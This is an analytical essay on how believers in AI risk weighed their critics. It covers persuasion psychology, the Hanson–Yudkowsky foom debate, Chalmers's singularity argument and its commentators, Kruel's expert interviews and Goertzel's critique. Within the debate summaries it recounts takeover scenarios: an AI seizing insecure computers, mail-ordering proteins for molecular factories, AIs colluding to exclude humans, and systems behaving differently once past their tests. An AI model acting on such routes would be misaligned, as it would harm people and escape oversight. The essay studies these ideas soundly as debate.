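People can also hold their position and come away less sure of it. In an early test described in Tormala and Petty's chapter, students argued against the exam proposal and then received invented feedback on their counterarguments. Nobody's opinion of the exam moved much, but students who were told their counterarguments were weak became less certain. Their opinions were also a weaker predictor of whether they would volunteer to make telephone calls about the policy (a correlation of 0.16, against 0.42 for students who received good feedback). Tormala and Petty later ran four more experiments with Joshua Clarkson. People who thought they had resisted badly again became less certain, and they were easier to persuade the next time.

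In the early test, good marks kept students' certainty high but did not raise it. Tormala and Petty suggest this was because certainty had started at about 7 out of 9, which left little room to rise, and because they had not told these students that the message was strong.

Derek Rucker and Petty studied people who try to find fault with a message and fail. When the message was very compelling, participants who tried to argue against it often ended up agreeing with it. They were then more certain of their new opinion than participants who had changed their minds just as much while thinking about the message more neutrally. Something similar may happen to a reader who tries to refute the case for AI risk and gives up, even though a newcomer who spends only an evening on it has little chance of finding a flaw. Someone who tries to defend the case and fails may likewise become a confident sceptic.

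### Groups that misjudge their critics

If these results carry over, a group that thinks its critics are weak would gain little or no certainty from defeating them, which matches the update implied by the likelihood ratio. A group that mistakes weak critics for strong ones would gain unjustified certainty and then be harder for a better critic to persuade.

Tormala and Petty's message was of only moderate quality, but students who were told it was the university's best case treated resisting it as an achievement. A believer who calls a critique "the best one out there" gives it nearly the same label and can easily overrate it in the same way. The label can be accurate even when the critique is poor, if no capable critic has written a better one. A professor's title could have a similar effect even when the professor has spent little time on the subject.

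Armstrong's 2013 post doesn't fit either description neatly, since he thought the leading AI researchers had barely tried and still attributed most of his confidence to the failed objections. We can't determine from the experiments how much of his confidence, or anyone else's in the community, came from misjudging critics, because we would need to know what members thought of particular critics at the time.

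A certainty rating of 6 out of 9 is not a probability, so a rise of half a standard deviation can't be compared with the factor of 13 that Armstrong's split may imply. We can tell that the students' certainty changed with the label, but not whether those who thought the message was strong became too certain, or by how much.

Most of these studies of inoculation and certainty lasted one session or a few days, and the longest interval, in Bassili's survey, was two weeks. None followed a community over years. The participants were mostly students, who worked alone and answered questions about exams or antibiotics. *Meta Cognition and Resistance to Political Persuasion* extends the work on certainty to real political attitudes, which are somewhat closer to the case of AI risk. But a member of LessWrong might see the same objection dozens of times and watch respected members dismiss it, while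 people who found it convincing left. Under those conditions, the small gain in certainty after one message might fade within a week or might accumulate.

### Weak arguments that work against their own side

A weak argument can also lower belief in the claim it supports. Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman named this the weak evidence effect in a 2011 paper with five experiments, described in a Brown University news release (2011). One question was how likely it was that at least a fifth of American cars would be hybrid or electric by 2025. People who first read that the Senate had passed a $250 tax credit for buying such a car gave lower estimates than people who read nothing about a credit. But other people who saw the sentence about the credit on its own rated it as evidence in favour.

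The effect also appeared when money was at stake. Participants could take a certain $10 or a bet that paid $30 if Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010. *Cognitive shortcuts in causal inference* reports that those who read that a newspaper had endorsed a single Republican candidate were less willing to bet on the party than those who read nothing. Fernbach and his colleagues think that people focus on the one cause mentioned and overlook better reasons for a Republican win that they would otherwise have thought of.

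On that account, the drop in belief is a mistake. Readers in a LessWrong discussion, *Weak supporting evidence can undermine belief*, suggested that the drop could be rational, just as faint praise in a reference counts against an applicant. One reader answered that this reasoning makes sense in politics but would mislead people when the weak evidence comes from a scientific study, which isn't written to persuade them.

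*A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) tested the rational explanation on 723 people with a game. Five hidden sticks are each between one and nine inches long, and a judge decides whether their average length is more than five inches. One contestant wins if the judge says "longer", and the other wins if the judge says "shorter". Both contestants can see all five sticks, but each may show the judge only one. A six-inch stick is slightly longer than the midpoint, so on its own it favours "longer". But if it is the longest stick that the contestant arguing for "longer" can show, the other sticks must be short.

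About two thirds of the participants expected contestants to show their strongest stick. After seeing a weak one, their average belief in that contestant's claim was 34.7 on a scale where 50 was neutral. The others, who expected something less than the strongest stick, averaged 50.1. The researchers did not assign these expectations, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they played. Still, the result fits the LessWrong readers' explanation well, and the explanation based on forgotten causes gives no reason to expect it.

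A weak argument that AI will be harmless could therefore leave a listener more worried than before. The added worry would be a mistake if the critic had looked at only one piece of evidence, unlike a contestant in the game, who sees more than one stick.

### Genuine dissent and the backfire effect

A group that lacks good critics can assign a member to play devil's advocate. In 2001, Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups that did this with groups in which one member sincerely disagreed. Sincere dissent led people to produce more and better ideas than any of three versions of the devil's advocate, which differed in what the others knew about the advocate's real opinion. In related work, Nemeth and other colleagues found that a devil's advocate could prompt people to think of further support for what they already believed.

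These experiments measured the ideas people produced, not how confident they became, so they are better evidence about the quality of a group's thinking than about its calibration. They give some support to Mill's demand that we hear opposing views from people who hold them. A believer who writes out the best case against AI risk in order to answer it is roughly like the devil's advocate. The exercise may be useful, but it probably can't replace an opponent who wants to win the argument.

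The evidence does not support the broader claim that criticism of any kind makes believers more extreme. The best-known evidence for such a "backfire effect" came from Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler in 2010. In one of their experiments, conservatives who read a correction of the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion became more likely to believe the claim. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter later tested corrections on 52 political issues in five experiments with more than 10,000 participants. None of the corrections triggered a backfire, even on polarised issues where it seemed most likely.

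So there is little reason to think that believers in AI risk became more convinced just because people told them they were wrong. Tormala and Petty found a different effect, in which students kept the same opinion and became surer of it only when they thought they had resisted a strong argument. Wood and Porter's results are not entirely reassuring about believers in AI risk, because their participants read corrections of factual claims that somebody could check, and in 2013 nobody could look up whether a superintelligence would be dangerous.

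## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate of 2008

One of Armstrong's commenters could think of only one informed opponent, Robin Hanson, who had argued with Yudkowsky in public five years earlier. Hanson and Yudkowsky shared the blog Overcoming Bias, and for most of November and December 2008 they debated there whether a single AI could suddenly outgrow the rest of the world. They debated again in person in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. The posts and a transcript of the live debate make up most of Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for such a sudden jump.

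Hanson was unusually well qualified as a critic. He had trained in physics and philosophy, worked for nine years as an AI researcher, and published papers on the economics of machine intelligence. Yudkowsky told the 2011 audience that Hanson was "the strongest critic by around an order of magnitude" and that there was no obvious runner-up.

Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would probably arrive within a century, that it would bring almost unprecedented risk, and that some people should already be working on how to make it friendly. Their largest disagreement was over the chance that one hand-coded AI would go, without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put this chance below 1 per cent and understood Yudkowsky to put it above 10 per cent.

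### Yudkowsky's case for a fast takeoff

Yudkowsky expected the takeoff to take weeks or hours, and in 2011 he pictured a small team working in a basement. Häggström (2013) described the scenario in similar terms on his blog. Near the end of the 2008 exchange, however, Yudkowsky said that his core argument didn't depend on this speed and would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years.

Yudkowsky began with the history of life. Natural selection produced cats and butterflies while the process of selection itself hardly changed, and humans produced science and computers with brains much like those of the first farmers. In both cases the products improved while the thing improving them stayed almost fixed. An AI that could rewrite its own program would be different, he argued, because every improvement could make it better at finding the next one. He compared this to using the interest on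 a bond to buy more bonds instead of spending it.

Feedback alone doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion, because the difficulty of finding improvements may grow faster than the AI's ability to find them. Yudkowsky's main evidence against this possibility came from human evolution. Over about five million years of roughly constant selection pressure, our ancestors' brains grew about fivefold and their abilities grew enormously, and each improvement did not seem to need exponentially more selection than the last. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain areas as we do, yet they do no science, so a fairly small change in design can make a very large difference in ability. He called this only a light suggestion, because the time since humans and chimpanzees diverged left room for much complex adaptation. He added that the comparison might not apply at all to AIs built by programmers.

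An AI would also have advantages that our ancestors lacked. Neurons fire perhaps two hundred times a second, while an ordinary processor in 2008 ran two billion cycles a second. An AI that was improving too slowly to matter might take over thousands of poorly secured computers, and it would then run every later improvement on all of them.

Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead because AI projects shared very little. Each wrote most of its own code, and one system could rarely use what another had learned, because the two represented it differently. The first project to cross the threshold would therefore build on its discoveries without sharing them. He thought its AI could then order custom proteins from a laboratory by email and use them to build molecular factories. Hanson replied that taking over the world might require "more than a few mail-order proteins".

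A simple equation, though not one that either man used, shows where they differed about feedback. Let *y* be an AI's ability, and suppose it improves at the rate

d*y*/d*t* = *c* × *y*^*p*

If *p* is 1, growth is exponential and every doubling takes equally long. If *p* is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. If *p* is above 1, each takes less time, and ability approaches infinity at a finite date unless something runs out. Yudkowsky thought it would be a strange coincidence if *p* were almost exactly 1, so he expected growth either to fizzle out or to explode. Hanson pointed out that economies contain dozens of factors that speed one another up, yet as a whole they have nearly always grown exponentially, with rare jumps to a faster rate.

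### Hanson's case against it

Hanson counted three sharp accelerations in the growth of human capacity, which came with the arrival of humans, farming and industry. From these he extrapolated that another jump might come within a century and leave the world economy doubling every week to every month. But he expected the whole economy to grow together, because the gains from each jump had been shared more widely than the last. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. When farming spread, perhaps half the gains went to the original farmers and half to neighbours who copied them, and the first industrial regions took an even smaller share. Hanson attributed this wider sharing to information leaking more easily.

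In a 2013 restatement, Hanson added that many dozens of factors affecting growth had come and gone over the last few million years, but growth had jumped only three times. AIs' ability to redesign themselves would be one more factor. If "many dozens" means sixty, the base rate for a jump is 5 per cent. Hanson's 1 per cent figure then also requires that a jump would stay inside a single project less than one time in five. His low figure therefore depends on his argument about sharing as well as on the growth record, which he called a weak guide.

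That second argument drew on research into innovation. Hanson said that most progress comes from many small improvements by many people, and that firms fail to keep these secret because staff change jobs, products reveal their design and everyone gains from common standards. A team working alone therefore has to outdo everyone else's combined improvements. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose group demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart planned to build tools that would help his team build better tools, which is close to Yudkowsky's feedback loop, but the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed. Yudkowsky answered that the loop had been too weak, since better software did not make Engelbart's engineers much better at engineering.

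Hanson's remaining argument was that a mind is powerful mostly because of its content, the very large number of separate things it knows and can do, and only slightly because of its general architecture. He compared minds to cities. New York, he argued, is valuable because of thousands of details that people worked out over time, and nobody could beat it by building a better street plan in the desert. He also cited Douglas Lenat, whose program Eurisko could modify itself but soon ran out of improvements. Lenat concluded that Eurisko had known too little, and he started Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky admired Eurisko but considered Cyc hopeless, and said he would fear it no more than a dictionary program.

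On this view, chimpanzees fell behind because humans had language, which let them pass on and accumulate what they learned, and chimpanzees could not copy it. Hanson accepted that something important had changed in our ancestors, but asked how many more changes of that size remained to be found. Yudkowsky replied that a better design would correct the many visible flaws in human reasoning. Hanson answered that he could see a car's bumper was too heavy without having any idea how to make a car.

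### How strong the objections were

Hanson's argument about sharing meets all four tests for a strong objection. It challenges premise 7, that AI systems will gain decisive power, in the form Yudkowsky was then defending. If correct, it would make a takeover by one project much less likely, and it rests on relevant research. Yudkowsky's reply that AI projects shared little was a reasonable answer in 2008, but it did not address Hanson's point that industries share far more than research groups do once they have products to sell.

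Hanson's objection from the growth record also qualifies, though it rests on only three cases. Yudkowsky replied that people with the same kind of brain had produced all the growth in Hanson's data from farming onwards, so the data could not show what would happen when brains improved. This reply weakens Hanson's objection considerably but doesn't refute it, because Yudkowsky's own comparison with human evolution relied on even fewer cases.

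Hanson's argument about content is harder to judge. The general argument was a serious challenge to the idea that a few insights would be enough, and Yudkowsky could offer only his impression that about ten more were needed. The appeal to Cyc was weaker, because Yudkowsky could specifically reply that the project had spent many years collecting knowledge and still did not learn quickly.

All three objections concerned how suddenly AI would gain power and how concentrated that power would be, so a reader learns little from them about whether the other premises could survive an able critic. Hanson never argued that a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to share human values. He expected values to keep changing, and gave the example of emulations, digital copies of human brains, that were only mildly upset by death because other recent copies survived. He did not think that was terrible.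 His view questions how bad the outcome would be, but it does not address the orthogonality thesis.

Hanson did not challenge instrumental convergence either. His economic models usually assume agents with selfish material desires, so he more or less took resource-seeking for granted. He thought such agents could still cooperate, and that future societies would probably enforce property rights well enough to leave a small but comfortable share to those who no longer produced anything. Yudkowsky feared that many AIs would instead coordinate to cut humans out of the legal system. If he was right, ruling out the single-project scenario would remove only one route to disaster.

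Hanson briefly questioned premise 6, that the systems' goals will be wrong. In a post of 5 December 2008, he suggested that careful developers could isolate their AIs, test the AIs' values and slow development near human level. Yudkowsky replied that testing could not settle the question, because an AI would later face conditions unlike those of the tests. He added that the task required mathematics nobody yet had, since the AI would have to keep exactly the right goals through a billion changes to itself. Hanson asked him to explain further why tests near human level would reveal nothing useful about later values. Hanson's objection was also a strong one, but it got only a few paragraphs in a debate that ran to hundreds of pages. At the close of the 2011 event, Yudkowsky listed issues they had not discussed at all, including whether the outcome would be bad for humans.

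Hanson was a capable critic, and the fact that he didn't challenge orthogonality perhaps counts a little in its favor. By the reasoning about faint praise, he might have raised a decisive objection if he had known one. But he was an economist arguing from the literature he knew best, and he had said at the start which disagreement he thought was largest.

### How readers scored it

The Jane Street audience voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would dominate more of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Before the debate, 45 people sided with Yudkowsky and 40 with Hanson. Afterwards, 32 sided with Yudkowsky and 33 with Hanson, so about twenty people had become undecided. Hanson remarked that contrarians usually win such votes and that this one was probably weak evidence about him.

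Online readers were often frustrated. One LessWrong commenter found the debate exasperating because Hanson and Yudkowsky talked past each other and never seemed to reach their core disagreement. Another had tried to write about it but kept finding gaps in Yudkowsky's argument, and was left with very little even after filling them with his best guesses. A third was preparing a summary whose outline alone had reached 28 pages. Yudkowsky had partly conceded the problem during the debate, when he listed his positions without their justifications because he and Hanson had not yet established what he believed.

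Short accounts of the debate tend to omit the point about concentration. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, whose author followed the debate as a new reader in 2008, describes Hanson as expecting a gradual change like the Agricultural or Industrial Revolutions. This description makes an economy doubling every month sound tamer than it would be. Yudkowsky himself had written that most opponents disputed "fast", whereas Hanson disputed "local".

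Listeners could also take Hanson as supporting Yudkowsky's side. In 2011 he told the audience that Yudkowsky might be right, that somebody ought to be working on the possibility, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. He admitted that brain emulation might produce a sudden local advantage, because an emulation that almost works is useless and one that works can be copied at once. Yudkowsky told him more than once that he seemed to be conceding a lot of probability. Hanson's concessions do support Yudkowsky in part, since an able opponent's agreement that a danger is worth studying is a reason to study it, but they don't support the claim that the danger is probable.

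Hanson's objections also hadn't failed in the sense that Armstrong's inference requires, so a believer would have been wrong to count him among the refuted critics. Neither he nor Yudkowsky persuaded the other, no neutral judge went through the replies, and the one audience that voted became less sure of both positions.

### Yudkowsky's restatement as economics

In 2008, Yudkowsky was surprised when Hanson asked whether his theory fitted observed growth rates, because it had never occurred to him that the theory should produce numbers. He took up the question in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013), which is about returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much further an AI improves when it uses its intelligence to become more intelligent.

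Yudkowsky introduced the question with the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. A chain reaction in a pile of uranium depends on *k*, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi's pile had a *k* of 1.0006, and its output doubled only every two minutes because a small fraction of the neutrons came out late. If the neutrons released immediately had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second. Someone who knew only the past readings could not have predicted this.

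Yudkowsky then described three futures. If returns are low, an AI gains less and less as it invests more effort, and machine intelligence makes little difference to the economy. If *k* is slightly above 1, AIs gradually speed up world growth and no single AI matters much. Yudkowsky attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. If *k* is well above 1 and the returns come quickly, the first AI to achieve this quickly outpaces the others.

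"Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics," Yudkowsky's 2013 paper, was a clear improvement on the blog posts. It answered some of the complaint about unstated premises by identifying the quantity the argument depended on, the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Yudkowsky also proposed that each side write down its assumed returns as a formal curve, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the curves. He did not claim to have done this, and he said that nobody had a strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI. Fermi had calculated in advance which layer of uranium would make his pile critical, but there was no such calculation for minds. The paper therefore explained why an intelligence explosion was possible without showing that one was likely.

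### The dispute now

Researchers within the field, notably Ben Garfinkel at Oxford, later expressed doubts about sudden takeoff as well. The philosopher David Thorstad went further than Hanson. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that machines may approach human intelligence, but denies that anyone has given good reason to expect them to far surpass it through self-improvement.

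Thorstad's most important evidence is that good ideas become harder to find. American regulators approved more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell by a factor of eighteen, and chips kept improving only because companies spent vastly more on research. Thorstad argues that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, so machine researchers will face it too. A single bottleneck can also limit progress. If an AI speeds up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster.

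Thorstad applies similar reasoning to evidence from one favourable stretch of history. The philosopher David Chalmers had suggested that small gains in intelligence yield large gains in what it can design. His example was Alan Turing, whose somewhat greater design ability led to the computer. Thorstad replies that one early success can't show that returns stay high through many rounds of improvement. Yudkowsky's comparison with chimpanzees has the same limitation, since it covers only the rise to human intelligence.

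The semiconductor case can also support the opposite conclusion. Progress continued for four decades because research effort grew, and companies that could copy AI researchers could increase that effort very quickly. Thorstad also argues that exponentially more computing has brought only linear gains in tasks such as chess and Go. But chess ratings are logarithmic, so each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds against a given opponent by ten. A linear rise in rating is therefore an exponential rise in those odds, and it isn't obvious which of the two measures intelligence.

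The evidence now includes actual AI development as well as history and analogy. By 2026 AI systems were writing much of the code at the companies that develop them and doing part of the research, so a version of Yudkowsky's feedback loop exists. AI has also progressed much faster than the older AI researchers Hanson trusted in 2008 expected, and it did so without brain emulation. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" that feeding raw data into the right architecture could produce human-level intelligence. Language models came close to doing that, while hand-entered knowledge like Cyc's contributed little.

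Hanson can also claim support from later developments. The raw data was mostly human writing, the accumulated content he had said a mind would need. The advances came from large companies with enormous computing budgets, and rivals have repeatedly caught up with one another by copying methods and hiring staff. No small team took over the world. Yudkowsky has since written that deep learning scaled and generalised faster and earlier than in the picture he had argued to Hanson. He regards this as a reason to expect more such surprises, but it is also a reason to trust that picture less.

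None of this settles whether *p* is above 1. AI can speed up research while the remaining problems grow harder, and rapid progress is consistent with either effect proving stronger in the end. If the takeoff is gradual and shared among many companies, developers will be able to examine the values of AI systems as they pass through roughly human ability, an opportunity Hanson asked about in 2008. They would still need to answer Yudkowsky's reply that a system may behave differently once conditions no longer resemble the tests.

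## Academics who were asked for their views, 2010 to 2013

Hanson argued with Yudkowsky for weeks because the question interested him, but many of the other academics who commented on AI risk in the next few years did so because they were asked. A few wrote full papers, and others sent a number and a sentence. They supplied much of the expert criticism that a believer could point to when Armstrong wrote his 2013 post.

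### Chalmers's argument and its 26 commentators

The philosopher David Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, gave a talk at the Singularity Institute's 2009 conference and developed it into a long paper, *The Singularity* (2010), for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He regretted that academics had mostly ignored the subject, and he set out the case in numbered premises so that opponents would have to say which one they denied. He argued that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, and AI more intelligent than any human within decades of that. Some decades later, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. He made all of this conditional on nothing, such as a war or a decision to stop, keeping intelligent systems from using their abilities.

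The last step depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, 49 generations increase intelligence more than a hundredfold. But Chalmers noted that the gains might shrink from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5, and so on, in which case intelligence would level off about 21 per cent above where it began. He called the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument and told opponents it was perhaps the most promising place to attack.

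The argument's conclusion is only that superintelligence will exist. Critics who attacked it were therefore testing premise 4, that people will build sufficiently capable systems, and the idea of an intelligence explosion, not any claim about the goals such systems would have.

The journal published its commentaries in 2012. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered 26 of them, whose authors included nine academic philosophers and eight AI researchers. He counted about four that endorsed the singularity, eleven that were sympathetic, three that were mildly sceptical and seven that rejected it outright. Four of those seven, he thought, had not really engaged with his argument. (He was judging his own critics, but he named them and described what each had said.)

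Most of the firm sceptics doubted that human-level AI was possible, or possible soon. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield thought AI would lack understanding, and others thought it would lack a body or a culture. Chalmers replied that engineers could give an AI a body and a society if it needed them. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander argued that nobody could design a mind better than ours without a complete theory of our own. Chalmers answered that artificial evolution or machine learning might produce one without such a theory. Selmer Bringsjord, a philosopher who also works on AI, used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary computers could never create a machine of a mathematically more powerful class. His objection draws on real expertise but doesn't address the argument, because mice and Einstein may well belong to the same class, and there could be a great deal of room for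 improvement within it.

Drew McDermott, an AI researcher at Yale, came closest to addressing the crucial assumption. He pointed out that a series of improvements, each exponentially smaller than the last, approaches a limit, and he doubted that any method of improvement could be extended forever. Chalmers replied that his definitions required every step to be at least a fixed size. That reply is logically correct, but it leaves open whether steps of that size will keep coming. Chalmers also said that he had discussed diminishing returns in 2010 and that McDermott had ignored this. That earlier discussion relied on the claim that small gains in design ability produce much larger gains in the things designed, a claim Thorstad later disputed. McDermott's objection probably passes all four tests for a strong objection, though he presented it badly.

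Daniel Dennett, one of the most famous living philosophers at the time, made a single concrete objection, which was that any measure of intelligence humans devise will be so human-centred that it distorts what it measures. Chalmers had largely dealt with this in 2010 by restating his argument without the word "intelligence". The restated argument needs only one ability that can be used to improve itself, such as programming, and another ability we care about that increases with it. Much more of Dennett's paper was about Chalmers's views on consciousness, including seven psychological explanations of why Chalmers held them. Dennett was certainly capable of making a serious objection, but his paper is weak evidence that he had none, because it was mostly about something else.

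Two of the best-known contributors sided with Chalmers, but neither of their papers tested the argument. The physicist Frank Tipler argued that the laws of physics make a singularity inevitable. He claimed that the universe must end in a collapse that follows a very particular pattern, and that only artificial intelligence could survive long enough to bring that pattern about. Chalmers thought most physicists would reject several of these steps. He added that an AI no more intelligent than a human might be enough, in which case Tipler's argument does not require superintelligence. Marcus Hutter, who had devised a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent, accepted that an explosion was likely and asked what it would look like. He distinguished an increase in speed from an increase in intelligence, and doubted that people outside the process, or even inside it, could observe it.

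The objection that most changed Chalmers's case came from inside the community of believers. Chalmers had argued that if blind evolution could produce human intelligence, engineers should be able to do it too. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom replied that intelligence may have evolved on very few planets, and that we would find ourselves on one of them however rare they were. Our existence is therefore weaker evidence than it seems about how hard intelligence is to produce. Because of this problem and worries about evolution's complexity, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role.

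LessWrong readers had welcomed the 2010 paper largely because it was respectable. One commenter hoped it would give junior academics permission to publish on a subject they already cared about. Readers liked the conclusion of Tipler's paper but thought its argument was bad and treated it with contempt. McDermott's paper got more attention. Writers at the institute agreed with him that some problems are probably hard to solve even when their solutions are easy to check, but denied that this made an intelligence explosion less plausible. One of them reported that McDermott had accepted the point. When asked, the same writer said that this didn't answer McDermott's whole paper, but that Chalmers's reply was adequate. The journal had printed a faulty draft of McDermott's paper by mistake, so its readers saw a flawed version of one of the more detailed critiques.

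Chalmers expressed "mild disappointment" that no commentator had focused on the proportionality thesis. He had told them it was the weakest point in his argument, but apart from McDermott's remarks on limits, they criticized other parts. If the thesis is false, the symposium was therefore unlikely to show it.

### Answers to a stranger's email

Alexander Kruel, a LessWrong member who posted as XiXiDu and doubted much of the case for AI risk, asked experts for their views and published their answers between 2011 and 2013. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* reproduces the email he sent them, in which he said that he was not a journalist, represented no publication and was interviewing them informally for a community blog. He then asked when AI would match humans at science and engineering, how much harder it would be to exceed that level, whether AI could become vastly superhuman within hours,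 days or a few years, and how likely it was to cause human extinction.

AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, a summary by a group that studies AI forecasts, covers 37 interviewees. Of the 27 it classified, 10 worked on general AI, 13 on other kinds of AI and 4 on something else. Kruel chose whom to email, and the sample excludes anyone who didn't reply. Twenty people gave full answers about dates. Their median estimates were a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2025, 50 per cent by 2035 and 90 per cent by 2070. Many of these experts therefore accepted premise 4 and expected it to hold within their own lifetimes.

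The academics differed widely on the chance of human extinction. Pat Hayes wrote "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Tim Finin gave 0.001, Brandon Rohrer less than 1 per cent and Peter Gacs about 1 per cent. Michael Dyer was certain that humans would lose their dominance and thought they would escape extinction only if "our robot masters" decided to keep some of them. Most gave little reasoning. Paul Cohen, who directed an information school at the University of Arizona, thought that a machine able to understand what it read would become vastly more productive than humans within days, weeks or months, but he never explained why he still put the chance of extinction near zero. He used the rest of his answer to complain about war, waste and hostility to science.

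The wording of the question caused some of the trouble. Kruel's early version asked for the probability of extinction "as a result of badly done AI", and defined badly done AI as AI that could modify itself and was "not provably non-dangerous". Nobody can prove that a complicated machine will be harmless in the real world, so practically any self-modifying AI would count as badly done, even one that turned out to be safe. Some respondents might reasonably have estimated the danger from AI in general, and others the danger from incompetent engineering.

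The demand for proof was also easy to criticize. J. Storrs Hall, who had written a book on machine ethics, compared it to requiring proof from a baby's DNA that the baby would never sin. Pei Wang, who was trying to build general AI at Temple University, asked whether the Wright brothers should have proved aeroplanes safe before building one. These are fair criticisms of the question and of the institute's research plans, but being unable to prove an AI safe is hardly a reason to worry less about it. Kruel later rewrote several questions, dropping the "badly done" label and the phrase "human-level". One reader thought that removing "human-level" had improved the answers "a lot". How good the experts seemed as critics therefore depended partly on how Kruel, a layman, had worded the questions he emailed them.

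Some familiar weak objections appeared too. William Uther, an AI researcher, suggested an off switch, which Omohundro had answered in 2008, and remarked that he had been connected to the Internet for years without becoming superhuman. But Uther and Hall also made three objections that deserved much more attention than they got:

- Hall said that gathering data and running experiments limit much of science, and that greater intelligence does nothing about this bottleneck. If he was right, a fast takeoff is much less likely.
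- Uther asked whether a laboratory of fifty researchers has more than human intelligence. If it does, why have laboratories not already designed better and better laboratories until they ran away from the rest of us? And if it does not, it is unclear what superhuman intelligence would mean.
- Uther also said that most AI researchers were building tools, "not artificial self-motivation". This is an objection to premise 5, that AI systems will pursue goals of their own, and Holden Karnofsky made a version of it central to his critique in 2012.

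Each of the three objections targets a step in the argument, would be reassuring if correct, and came from someone who knew how research or AI systems worked. Believers had partial answers. For instance, an AI might run many experiments at once, and it can copy itself, which a laboratory can't. Uther had anticipated the first answer, saying that some parts of learning about a system can't be done in parallel. But the objections were only a few sentences each, given among answers to other questions, and nobody developed them. One popular comment on the interview made fun of Uther for describing software that turns a description into a program, because such software already exists and is called a compiler. Another reader was "sick of the complete lack of charity" and pointed out that the experts almost certainly knew more about machine learning than the people mocking them.

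Brief, unpaid answers like these can show what first occurs to an expert, but not much about what the expert could have argued after a month's work. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an expert who studied the case properly would have a 60 per cent chance of finding a flaw and that readers would recognise half of all good objections. If 5 per cent of Kruel's respondents studied it before replying, a guess but perhaps a generous one, each had a 1.5 per cent chance of producing a good objection that readers would recognise. Even if readers never mistook a bad objection for a good one, 37 independent failures would multiply the odds that the argument is sound by only about 1.75.

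The experts' low estimates should be discounted to the same degree. A believer could fairly ignore Finin's estimate of 0.001 if he also ignored Finin's failure to refute the argument. Hayes's answer of zero was the least defensible, because someone who really assigns a probability of zero can never raise it, whatever the evidence.

In 2010 a LessWrong member who had written to experts posted one anonymous reply, which described the community as a cult around "the haphazard musings of a high school dropout". Some readers dismissed the reply because it made false statements about Yudkowsky and gave no real reasoning. Another reader said that such a summary might come from someone with nothing to say or from someone with damning arguments, and that they would have to hear the arguments to know which.

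### Critics who were building general AI

Ben Goertzel had more reason than most to study the case, because he was trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the breadth of human ability. The Singularity Institute had helped to fund his open-source project OpenCog in 2008, and he had held the title of director of research at the institute. By 2010, readers influenced by the institute were telling him that building AGI without a proof of safety amounted to killing everybody. He replied in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (Goertzel, 2010), which IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, also published.

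The "Scary Idea" was that anyone who succeeded in building advanced AGI without a provably safe design would very probably end the human race. Goertzel agreed that AGI could wipe out humanity. But he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had found no clear argument that it probably would, so he put one together himself. It had four premises:

1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not be friendly to humans.
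2. Human values are fragile, so an AI with roughly human values could quickly come to disregard them.
3. Once AGI reaches a certain level, a fast takeoff is fairly likely.
4. A fast takeoff from a design that nobody has proved safe will very probably produce an AI that does not respect people's right to exist.

Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible and doubted the other three. He thought human values were fairly robust, because they had changed a great deal over history and already took many forms. He expected progress to be gradual until some system had obviously reached the level of a very intelligent human, and expected a fast takeoff only after that. He said he had no strong sense of how probable the fourth premise was. He suspected this depended on features of AGIs that researchers would identify over the following years and decades, partly by experimenting with early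 systems. His best point was that a disaster can't be assumed probable just because it has been shown to be possible.

This is a strong objection by all four tests. It identifies the gap between the two theses and the prediction of catastrophe, where the argument needs premises 6 and 7. In 2010 nobody had filled that gap in a form that Goertzel could find. His particular doubts are weaker. Human values have survived many changes among humans, but that is little evidence about a machine that shares only some of them. He also argued at length that provable safety was infeasible, partly because aliens might be waiting to eat us once our IQ reached 333. Infeasibility counts against the institute's solution but does not reduce the danger. He also criticized the first premise too little. Engineers do not pick minds at random, so even if nearly all possible minds are unfriendly, that is weak evidence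 about the minds people will build.

Within three days, the essay had prompted a LessWrong member to post a list of things the institute ought to publish. Other readers asked whether Goertzel was right that Bostrom also rejected the Scary Idea. But one commenter said he took Goertzel no more seriously than a young-earth creationist, because Goertzel's writing on AGI was full of "magical thinking". Even if that was a fair description of Goertzel's other work, his complaint about the missing argument did not depend on that work.

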